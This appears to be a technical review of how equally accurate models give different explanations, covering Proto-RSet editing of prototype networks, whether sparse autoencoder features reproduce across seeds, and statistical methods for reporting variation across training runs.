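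The configurations that Schaffer and colleagues chose as examples show that changing the seed can reverse an explanation, but not how often this happens. The noise level also had a strong influence, and some levels led mostly to one regime.

A model can also get the label "unexplainable" when its maps follow a pattern. For example, a model with aligned maps for half its images and inverted maps for the other half would get this label. The maps from the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, one of the published classifiers, were inverted for animals but unexplainable for other objects.

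### Why the training loss cannot choose between the maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a simple one-layer transformer can make optimal predictions with any of the three kinds of map. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let $e_n$ be the evidence for a class in patch $n$, and $E$ the sum over all patches. The attention layer multiplies $E$ by a number $\alpha$ and adds it to each token, and the last layer divides by $\alpha$ and takes the logarithm. The class token starts at zero, so its score is

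$$\log\left(\frac{\alpha E}{\alpha}\right) = \log E,$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. A patch token already contains its own evidence, so its score is

$$\log\left(\frac{\alpha E + e_n}{\alpha}\right) = \log\left(E + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}\right).$$

Suppose the object patch has evidence 8 and two background patches have evidence 1 each, so that $E = 10$.

| $\alpha$ | Class score | Object patch | Background patch | Map |
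|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | log 18 = 2.89 | log 11 = 2.40 | Aligned |
| −1 | 2.30 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 9 = 2.20 | Inverted |
| 100 | 2.30 | log 10.08 = 2.311 | log 10.01 = 2.304 | Almost flat |

All three models give exactly the same class score, so no loss based on class scores can prefer one of them.

The patch scores can vary freely because the prediction doesn't use them. In a ProtoPNet, the last layer adds up the same similarities that the user sees, so changing them would usually change the class scores. Equally accurate ProtoPNets can still differ in which parts they learn and how much weight they give to each. Proto-RSet lets users explore differences in the weights.

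### How Proto-RSet finds many good last layers

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues introduced Proto-RSet in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* to let people correct a ProtoPNet without retraining it. Proto-RSet starts with one trained ProtoPNet, the reference model, and keeps its backbone and prototypes fixed. Only the last layer's weights can change, and each prototype can contribute only to its own class.

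Let $w$ be the list of these weights, $\ell(w)$ the training loss, and $w^*$ the weights with the lowest loss. The slope of the loss is zero at $w^*$, so a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^T H (w - w^*).$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from $w^*$. Proto-RSet accepts all weights with an estimated loss of at most $\theta$, which was $1.1\,\ell(w^*)$ in most experiments. These weights form an ellipsoid around $w^*$, which is easy to store and search. To sample a model, Proto-RSet picks a random direction from the centre and moves part of the way to the boundary.

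Limiting each prototype to its own class also saves memory. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, a full last layer has 400,000 weights, and its Hessian would take up 640 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. With one weight per prototype, the Hessian takes up 16 megabytes. The paper gives these sizes as 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.

To remove prototype $j$, the software looks for acceptable weights with $w_j = 0$. Minimising the approximate loss under this condition shows that removal raises it by at least

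$$\Delta_j = \frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

If $\Delta_j$ is larger than $\theta - \ell(w^*)$, the software reports that it cannot remove the prototype within the permitted loss.

As an invented example, take two prototypes with weights of 2 and a best loss of 0.30, so the loss may rise by 0.03. If the prototypes usually respond to the same images, the Hessian might be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.020 & 0.018 \\ 0.018 & 0.020 \end{pmatrix}.$$

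Removing the second prototype then raises the loss by only 0.0076, because the first prototype's weight can increase from 2 to 3.8 to compensate. If the off-diagonal values were 0, the first prototype could not compensate, so the loss would rise by 0.04 and the software would not allow the removal.

The same happens in real models. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the least auklet, a seabird, the edited model still predicted the same species, but the weight of another prototype rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

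A user can also require a prototype to have a minimum weight. The acceptable weights then no longer form an ellipsoid, so the software applies these requirements after all removals and solves a separate optimisation problem. If no acceptable model meets the user's requests, the software can add randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes and recalculate the set.

### Accuracy, speed and the user study

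Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on images of birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. Tuning to find each reference model took 72 GPU-hours, and calculating the set then took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. Next, they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one at a time. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

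Deleting the prototypes and optimising the remaining last-layer weights from scratch also preserved accuracy, but took much longer. Proto-RSet's advantages are therefore its speed and its warning about prototypes the model needs. Its guarantee covers the approximate training loss, not accuracy on new images.

For the user study, the researchers added a coloured square to every training image of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They trained ProtoPNet on these images and chose a model that appeared to rely on the squares. It had 1,509 prototypes, 27 of which clearly marked only a square. Online participants then looked for such prototypes and removed them.

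Donnelly and colleagues used four methods to apply each participant's removals. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method, retrains the network with a penalty for forbidden prototypes. The validation images had no added squares.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
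| Set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet needed about a forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time, and its effect on accuracy was much more predictable. Retraining only the last layer took four times as long as Proto-RSet and reduced accuracy by about as much. The retraining time covers a single update, whereas Proto-RSet's covers every update a participant made, so the comparison understates Proto-RSet's speed advantage. Retraining could also leave some weight on prototypes that the user had removed. Participants took 33.6 minutes on average, including the time they spent looking at images.

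The study is weaker evidence that ordinary users can identify bad prototypes. The researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished because they found too few of the 27 obvious cases or removed more than two prototypes from images without squares. The remaining 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes, about three times the number of obvious cases. Coloured squares are also much easier to recognise than a misleading feature in a medical scan.

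### A prototype that the software would not remove

Donnelly and colleagues also edited a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. They judged 10 of its 21 prototypes to be duplicates or to lie off the lesion. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It blocked the removal of the tenth. When the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

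The refusal occurred because the original model had no substitute for the tenth prototype, not because the image region behind it is essential for the diagnosis. In a further experiment, the researchers added 25 random training patches as prototypes, nine of which turned out to show mostly background. They could then remove those nine and all ten original targets without lowering accuracy below 70.4%. The new model had 27 prototypes instead of 12, so the explanation became longer.

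### What the fixed backbone leaves out

Proto-RSet covers variation only in the weights given to an existing collection of prototypes. Training with another seed could produce a different collection, and the ellipsoid does not show which prototypes that collection would contain. Two reference models trained with different seeds would each have their own ellipsoid, and the prototypes in one might have no counterpart in the other.

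Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* that changing only the last layer explores a small part of the possible models. Their method trains ten concept bottleneck models together on a shared, frozen backbone. These models first predict named concepts, such as "stripes", and then use them to predict the class. Each model has its own small trainable modules, and a penalty discourages the models from producing similar concept predictions.

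They counted how many different concepts appeared among the ten most important concepts of at least one model. The count would be 10 if all models had the same top ten, and 100 if there were ten models and no two shared any of their top ten. They included only models whose combined error on classes and concepts was within 0.03 of the reference model's.

| Method | Birds | Animals (AwA2) | CIFAR-10 |
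|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 51 | 43 | 36 |
| Training for diversity | 63 | 59 | 61 |

Changing only the seed produced considerable variety, and training for diversity produced more. Comparing a few ordinary runs can therefore underestimate how much equally good models could differ, even if it correctly shows how much such runs usually differ.

How consistent the models appear also depends on whether researchers compare the concepts the models predict or the concepts they use to choose a class. For two similar bird species, concept predictions from models trained with different seeds were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80. But the count of 51 on the bird data shows that the models relied on many different concepts to choose the class.

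### A threat to explanations or a choice between models

Rudin and colleagues see the Rashomon effect mainly as an opportunity. If many models are equally accurate, a user can choose one that is fairer, simpler or closer to expert knowledge with little or no loss of accuracy. In an example from Feng and colleagues, ten models predicted wavy hair from photographs of faces with similar accuracy, but the gap between groups on a standard fairness measure ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. ProtoPNeXt's searches found similarly wide differences in prototype scores among models of about equal accuracy.

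The argument is strongest for tabular data, the focus of Rudin and colleagues' paper. Algorithms can list every good model of certain simple kinds, so users can see all the options. With part-prototype models, users can choose only from those that a particular method finds.

The same variety can undermine trust in any single model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that relying on one clinical model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions, and finds that ensembles that can decline to answer reduce this problem. But an ensemble makes explanations longer, and there may be many equally good ensembles, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* points out.

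*X Hacking* (2024) describes how a dishonest analyst could search through accurate models for one whose explanation supports a predetermined view. A drug company, for instance, could look for a model that shows no link between its product and harmful side effects. Even if the explanation described that model correctly, a reader who saw only that explanation could not detect the search.

Whether it matters that equally accurate models give different explanations depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant to show how a deployed model works, the other models are not a problem. They even help if the deployed model turns out to rely on a coloured square, because one of them may be better. They are a problem for someone who wants to learn which features distinguish two diseases.

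A Rashomon set can provide better evidence of a feature's importance than a single model, because researchers can check whether the feature matters in every good model they find. But the result depends on which models the set includes. In the skin-lesion model, one prototype seemed indispensable until the researchers added 25 alternatives.

To guard against selective reporting, Feng and colleagues recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance, applying them to separate data, checking models for misleading concepts, and publishing the whole set of models alongside the chosen one. For an edited ProtoPNet, this would mean deciding which kinds of prototype to remove before looking at test accuracy, and publishing the refused removals as well as the successful ones.

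## Checking whether two runs learned the same parts

Two runs can get similar scores but learn different parts, so a direct test has to pair up the parts from the two runs and measure how well each pair agrees. These tests are best developed for sparse autoencoders, networks that split another model's internal activity into many separate features.

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector $x$ of the model under study as

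$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, and $z_k$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The encoder calculates the strengths and the decoder stores the directions. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

Scores for a whole dictionary cannot show whether two runs found the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on little data matched a reference on several metrics, but that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

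### One-to-one matching

Features have no fixed order, so the twelfth feature in one run may correspond to the three-thousandth in another. Researchers therefore compute the cosine similarity between every feature of run A and every feature of run B. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The share matched is the percentage of pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.7.

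Here is an invented table for two runs with three features each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Matching each feature of run A to its closest feature in run B would match both A1 and A2 to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 first, because 0.95 is the highest value, leaves A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.22, the highest of the six possible pairings. Two of these three pairs reach 0.7, so the share matched is 67%, compared with 33% for the earlier pairing. The method needs a threshold because it pairs features like A3 and B3 only when no others are left.

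### Why dictionary size matters

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same text in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

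Features without a counterpart in the other run could still be easy to interpret. One had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the feature it was paired with. It responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the description predicted the feature's activity.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found much better agreement with a dictionary of only 15 features. They trained it on sentences that a language model wrote while reasoning, and repeated the training with five seeds. Across the ten pairs of runs, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched. The two studies also differ in their models and data, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less overlap within their own experiments on Pythia.

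A small dictionary has room only for the strongest patterns, which the data determine fairly firmly. A large one also has to represent rare and fine-grained patterns, and there may be many almost equally good ways to divide these up. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dictionary size using artificial data with known features. With 3,072 true features and a dictionary of the same size, a common type of autoencoder learned directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones averaged 0.98. With 12,288 true features and a dictionary to match, the average fell to 0.18.

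Some of the disagreement between runs may be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. The features that almost never reappeared across seeds were concentrated in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that did reappear. In an artificial example with 20 features in a single plane, each feature was found again only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

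Two runs could divide the same part of an object into different prototypes. One run might split a bird's head into beak and crown, and another into eye and throat. Matching the prototypes one-to-one would then show poor agreement even though both runs rely on the head.

The matching rule affects the result too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several features in one run match the same feature in another. Under this looser rule, a feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs.

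### Do matched features do the same thing?

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and matched their features by decoder direction. Li then removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first.

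Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. In the setting with the lowest share, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, but 208 of these failed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the passes are not due to chance. Halving the dictionary for one layer of DINOv2 raised the share from 40.5% to 69.9%, which is further evidence that dictionary size affects how many pairs pass.

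Features with similar directions can fail because they respond to different parts of an image. Li's cheaper test takes this into account by comparing what the two features add to the activations:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the two features' decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the features' strengths across the same image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features ($r = 1$) with $c = 0.95$ but $\rho = 0.6$ have an error of 0.86, far above the limit of 0.25. This test wrongly predicted the result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on encoder and decoder directions.

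### Agreement that comes from the starting point

Runs can also agree because they started from the same initialization. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a more stable autoencoder for vision models. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that that autoencoder's runs all began with identical decoder directions.

On DINOv2, the average cosine distance between matched features was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starting points and 0.243 for archetypal autoencoders. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary autoencoders the same fixed starting point, the distance fell to 0.068. The shared starting point therefore explains the agreement better than the archetypal design does. They recommend tracking the distance throughout training, because runs can converge only if they start apart.

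### How often the seed decides which method wins

Researchers usually choose between autoencoder designs by benchmark scores, without matching features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether the top-scoring design stays the same when the seed changes. Chanin trained four variants of one design that differed in a single setting, using three seeds for each, and compared them on 34 metrics.

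The same variant won with all three seeds on only nine of the 34 metrics. On sixteen metrics there were two different winners, and on the other nine a different variant won with each seed. If the winners were random, each metric would have a 1 in 16 chance of having the same winner all three times, so we would expect about two such metrics. Nine is clearly more, but several of these metrics measure closely related aspects of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations.

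Chanin also split the variance of each metric into three parts. $V_\text{variant}$ is the variance between the variants' average scores, $V_\text{seed}$ is the average variance between seeds of the same variant, and $V_\text{checkpoint}$ is the average variance between checkpoints of the same run. The variant's share is

$$\frac{V_\text{variant}}{V_\text{variant} + V_\text{seed} + V_\text{checkpoint}}.$$

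In the table, sparse probing tests how well a few features predict a labelled attribute, and spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting features reduces the bias of a deliberately biased classifier.

| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features in use | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |
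| Spurious correlation removal, 20 features | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

For the last metric, the seed accounted for about fourteen times as much variance as the variant. The version with 113 datasets was much less sensitive to the seed, so using more test data may make a metric more reliable.

Chanin treats a variant share above 20%, which seven metrics reached, as reliable evidence of a difference, and a share of 10% to 20% as weak evidence. These limits come from simulated scores in which neither the variant nor the seed had any effect, so they are too lenient when seeds matter. Even if all variants were equally good, their three-seed averages would vary by about a third as much as single seeds do. For spurious correlation removal with 20 features, the seed's share is 68%. A third of that is 23%, more than the 15% attributed to the variant,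 so the seed alone could explain the variant's share.

Chanin warns that three seeds are the minimum for such a split and that the individual shares are imprecise, although the metrics stayed in roughly the same order when the data were resampled. The checkpoint share also includes real improvement during training, so the variant's share looks smaller for metrics that improve steadily.

### From features to image prototypes

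Cosine similarity works for autoencoders because both dictionaries describe activations of the same fixed model. Each ProtoPNet run trains its own backbone and added layers, so the same coordinate can represent different features in different runs. Suppose two runs learn the same two visual features but store them in the opposite order. A prototype that is $(1, 0)$ in run A is then $(0, 1)$ in run B. Their cosine similarity is 0, even though both prototypes respond identically to every image.

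*From Confusion to Clarity* measures the distance between prototypes from different runs. This measure has the same problem unless the runs share a feature space, which a frozen backbone would provide.

The alternative is to show both models the same images and compare where and how strongly their prototypes respond. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this for individual units of vision models with different designs and training tasks. The method resizes activation maps to the same grid and correlates each pair of units over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. This typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as a person's head or the colour red.

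In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Two units matched only if each was the other's closest match. Larger models shared more units, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the matching procedure alone cannot explain the result.

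A third method handles concepts that one model spreads over several units. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, used all the activations in one layer of a model to predict a concept's strength in another model, then correlated the predicted and actual strengths. They caution that two concepts can have the same top images but unrelated strengths on the rest. Prototypes from two runs could likewise look the same when compared by their best matches but behave differently on other photographs.

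No published study appears to have matched prototypes between separately trained part-prototype models in this way. In 2023, Nauta and Seifert listed the effect of randomness on these models' explanations as a question for future work. The methods for units need little change to answer it. For prototype $j$ of run A and prototype $k$ of run B, the similarity table would contain

$$r_{jk} = \operatorname{corr}_{x,u}\left(s^A_j(x,u),\; s^B_k(x,u)\right),$$

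where $s(x,u)$ is the similarity score at grid cell $u$ of image $x$. For a ProtoPNet trained on birds, each species would have its own 10 × 10 table. With about 30 test images and 49 cells per image, every correlation would rest on roughly 1,470 pairs of values. Neither run should have trained on these images, because a prototype matches its own source patch almost perfectly.

The threshold of 0.7 should not be reused unchanged. Head and wing prototypes both respond more to the bird than to the background, so their maps may be correlated even though they mark different parts. The correlations between different prototypes within one run would show how high this baseline correlation is.

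PIP-Net needs a further check because its prototypes are channels of a pretrained backbone. If two runs start from the same backbone, each channel initially responds to the same patterns in both. Measuring agreement before and after training would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared backbone.

Duplicates would also distort the share of prototypes matched. If run A has three head prototypes for a species and run B has one, two of run A's will be unmatched or poorly matched, even though both runs learned the head. Reporting both the one-to-one share and the number of prototypes with any close counterpart would distinguish duplicated parts from missing ones.

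The six bird ProtoTrees released with CaBRNet would allow a first test without new training. Classes share prototypes in these trees, so the comparison would need one large table covering all species.

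## How to measure and report variation across runs

Matching the prototypes of two saved models shows whether those two models agree. Testing the broader claim that the training method usually produces such agreement requires more runs. What should differ between the runs depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim | What to vary | Unit to resample |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model has the property | Test images | Image, or patient if patients have several images each |
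| This training method produces models with the property | Training data, random choices and tuning | Run |
| The method does so on new datasets | Datasets, with several runs on each | Dataset |

For one trained model, global size is an exact count. Local size and the consistency score depend on the test images, so their uncertainty comes from those images. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) make the same point about accuracy in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. If researchers cannot retrain a finished model, the test data are the only remaining source of variation.

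Cross-validation supports claims about the training method. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the procedure estimates the average error of models trained on other samples of data, rather than the error of the model being evaluated. A mean local size over five folds likewise describes the method, so a hospital that trains a sixth model on all the data and deploys it has to measure that model's local size separately.

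Claims about new datasets are the hardest to support. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically include only three to five datasets, too few for a powerful statistical test across datasets. PIP-Net was more accurate than ProtoPNet on all four datasets in the cross-validation study, but if a coin toss decided the winner on each dataset, one of the two models would still win all four 1 time in 8.

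### Separate data for tuning and final scores

Nested cross-validation avoids the inflated scores that come from tuning and testing on the same images:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four folds again into inner folds, and use these to choose the hyperparameters and the number of epochs.
3. Retrain with the chosen settings on all four outer folds.
4. Score this model once on the fold set aside.
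5. Repeat until each outer fold has served as the test set.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds produces five final models. These can have different hyperparameters, so the spread of their scores includes the effect of tuning. The method requires many more training runs, however. The ProtoPNet study of breast masses tried 30 hyperparameter combinations on five folds and then trained a final model, for a total of 151 training runs. Nested cross-validation with four inner folds would have taken 605.

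A single fixed test set, as Schlinge and colleagues used, also separates selection from scoring and costs less.

Bates and colleagues use "nested cross-validation" to mean a way of estimating how wide a confidence interval should be, rather than a way of tuning a model. A paper that reports nested cross-validation should therefore say which kind it used.

### What ± 0.19 means after four runs

Three different quantities can follow a ± sign. For $n$ runs with values $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, they are

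$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{half-width} = t_{n-1}\,\text{SE}.$$

The standard deviation $s$ describes how much individual runs differ, and it does not shrink systematically as researchers add runs. The standard error (SE) describes the uncertainty of the mean. A 95% confidence interval extends $t_{n-1} \times \mathrm{SE}$ on either side of the mean, and intervals calculated this way would contain the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is larger when there are few runs because they give only a rough estimate of $s$. It is 3.18 for four runs and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

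On the bird images, ProtoPNet's ratio of negative to positive weights was 0.25 ± 0.19 (mean ± standard deviation) over four folds. The standard error is 0.19/2 = 0.095, and the 95% interval is 0.25 ± 0.30. The lower limit is negative, which a ratio can't be, so a symmetric interval fits this property poorly. The data are compatible with an average from about 0 to 0.55. With the four individual values, a reader could calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale instead.

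Someone who plans to retrain the model needs a wider range, because a single new run varies more than an average does. The half-width of the range for the next run is $t_{n-1}\,s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, or 0.68 here, so that run's ratio could plausibly be as high as 0.93.

Papers should also state whether they used $n-1$ or $n$ as the divisor in the standard deviation, since some software uses $n$ by default. With four runs, using $n$ makes the standard deviation 13% smaller.

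### Paired differences for pruned models

After pruning, the mean ratio was 0.19 ± 0.13. Each pruned model comes from one of the unpruned models and shares its training images, seed and most of its prototypes, so a run with an unusually high ratio before pruning will probably have one afterwards too. Subtracting the ratios within each pair removes this shared variation. Treating the two sets of four models as independent ignores the pairing and gives a change of −0.06 ± 0.28.

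The values in this table are invented, but they reproduce the published means and standard deviations.

| Fold | Unpruned | Pruned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The paired interval is −0.06 ± 0.10, about a third as wide as the unpaired one. It still includes zero, as would the interval from any other set of pairs that matches the published figures. The standard deviation of a difference is at least the difference between the two standard deviations, here 0.06, so the half-width is at least 0.095. The published results therefore cannot show that pruning lowers the ratio on birds.

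The same calculation does not settle whether accuracy was affected, because the half-width of the interval around the 1.06-point drop could be as small as 0.8 points or as large as 5.0, depending on how the runs pair up.

Pairing also helps when researchers compare two designs. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training both on the same series of random data splits. They also suggest reusing seeds, although this may achieve little for the initial weights if the architectures differ. For independent runs, the variance of an unpaired difference is the sum of the two variances, so standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.13 give a standard deviation of 0.23 for the difference. Their appendix adds the standard deviations instead, which would give 0.32.

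### Overlapping folds

All the intervals above assume independent runs. With four folds, any two runs share two thirds of their training images, so their results tend to err in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs, the usual interval is too narrow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

For four runs with an assumed correlation of 0.3, the interval for ProtoPNet's ratio widens by a factor of 1.65, from ± 0.30 to ± 0.50. The correlation cannot be estimated from the four values alone.

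Bates and colleagues demonstrated the problem on simulated data with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. These intervals were calculated from errors on individual observations, so 1.6 is not a general correction for the spread between folds. Their own method gave nearly correct coverage in many examples. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) confirmed that the method's intervals contain the true value more often than the usual ones, but found that they varied a lot, were too wide for small samples and took more computation.

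Bouthillier and colleagues prefer the bootstrap to cross-validation. For each run, they draw a training set at random with replacement and test on the images that were not drawn. This simulates drawing new datasets, and unlike in cross-validation, the number of runs doesn't determine the size of the training set. However, a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, so a prototype model has fewer images to take prototypes from. With medical images, researchers should draw patients instead of images.

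### Varying everything at once or one thing at a time

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much different sources of randomness affect performance on five tasks: two in vision, two in language and one in predicting how peptides bind to immune proteins. They changed one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each, and ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches per search method.

Resampling the data caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as initial weights on average. The usual practice of changing only the seed can therefore miss the largest source of variation.

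They advise randomising as many sources of variation as possible in every run. This makes the average more reliable, because if all runs share one data split, they also share its effect on the results, and adding runs cannot average that effect out. At best, even 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights estimated average performance no more precisely than two fully independent repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter search. When everything except the search was randomised, 100 runs were as precise as 2 to 100 such repetitions, depending on the task.

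Apicella and colleagues recommend changing each source of variation separately under controlled conditions, as they did with their pools of 100 networks. This shows what causes the variation, and therefore what a developer would need to control to reduce it. Randomising all the sources together shows how much the result would change if someone repeated the whole procedure.

A one-at-a-time design holds the other sources of variation at one arbitrary value each, so the measured effect of the seed might be different with another data split. The separate variances also don't add up to the total, as Bouthillier and colleagues point out, because the sources interact. Neither design can detect the effect of a source it never changes. Apicella and colleagues kept the training data fixed, so their finding that initial weights mattered most on tabular data does not contradict the larger effect of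 data sampling.

A crossed design can measure the variation from data samples and from seeds at once. For example, researchers could train on each of four data samples with each of five seeds, for 20 runs in total. Variance component analysis, which *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* recommends, then splits the total variance between the sources, much like the split for sparse autoencoder benchmarks. For PIP-Net, this would show whether the data or the seed caused the large spread in global size on NICO.

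### How many runs are enough?

The next table shows how precisely a given number of independent runs measures a normally distributed property. The last column gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one.

| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean, in standard deviations | True standard deviation ÷ measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
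| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Many of the prototype studies use three runs, which give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. Going from three runs to ten narrows both intervals greatly, but each further improvement requires more extra runs than the last.

Some quantities need more runs to estimate reliably. Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools of networks to see how reliably smaller pools would estimate the fraction of networks with nearly the best accuracy. With 10 networks, the median standard deviation of the estimate was 0.097, so an estimate could easily be off by 0.1 or more. The median fell to 0.046 with 50 networks and 0.032 with 100. They warn that 100 networks won't suit every study, and suggest that researchers first decide how small an effect they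 want to detect.

Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for comparing two methods. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that method A beats method B in a random pair of runs. To keep the rates of false positives and false negatives at 5% each, the number of runs of each method must be at least

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma - 0.5)}\right)^2.$$

This gives 29 runs for $\gamma = 0.75$, their recommended threshold for a meaningful improvement, and 181 for $\gamma = 0.6$. The measure depends only on which method does better in each pair, so it also suits skewed properties such as the weight ratio.

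The main objection to multiple runs is the computing time, which depends mostly on whether each run repeats the hyperparameter search. In one of Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours when all the runs reused the settings from one search. For ProtoPNeXt, another 100 runs with the best settings from its search would take about 200 GPU-hours, less than the 288 allotted to the search.

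Researchers without the resources for this can vary all the sources at once in ten runs instead of studying each separately. They can also measure easy properties, such as global size, in every run and measure those that take more work, such as expert ratings, only in a few runs picked at random before anyone has seen the results. Freezing the backbone also saves time, but the spread then excludes any variation that training the backbone would add.

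### Stable accuracy does not mean stable explanations

Checking only that accuracy is stable across runs is unsafe, as Le and Cao (2026) show in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they then used a program to search for a proof that no pixel change up to a certain size can alter the predicted digit. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the program finds a proof.

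| Images | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Mean certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation of certified robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, permitted change 0.006 | 0.057 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits, permitted change 0.007 | 0.057 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits, permitted change 0.008 | 0.057 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Frost on Mars, six sizes of change | 0.198 | 39.1 to 77.3 | 4.9 to 11.8 |

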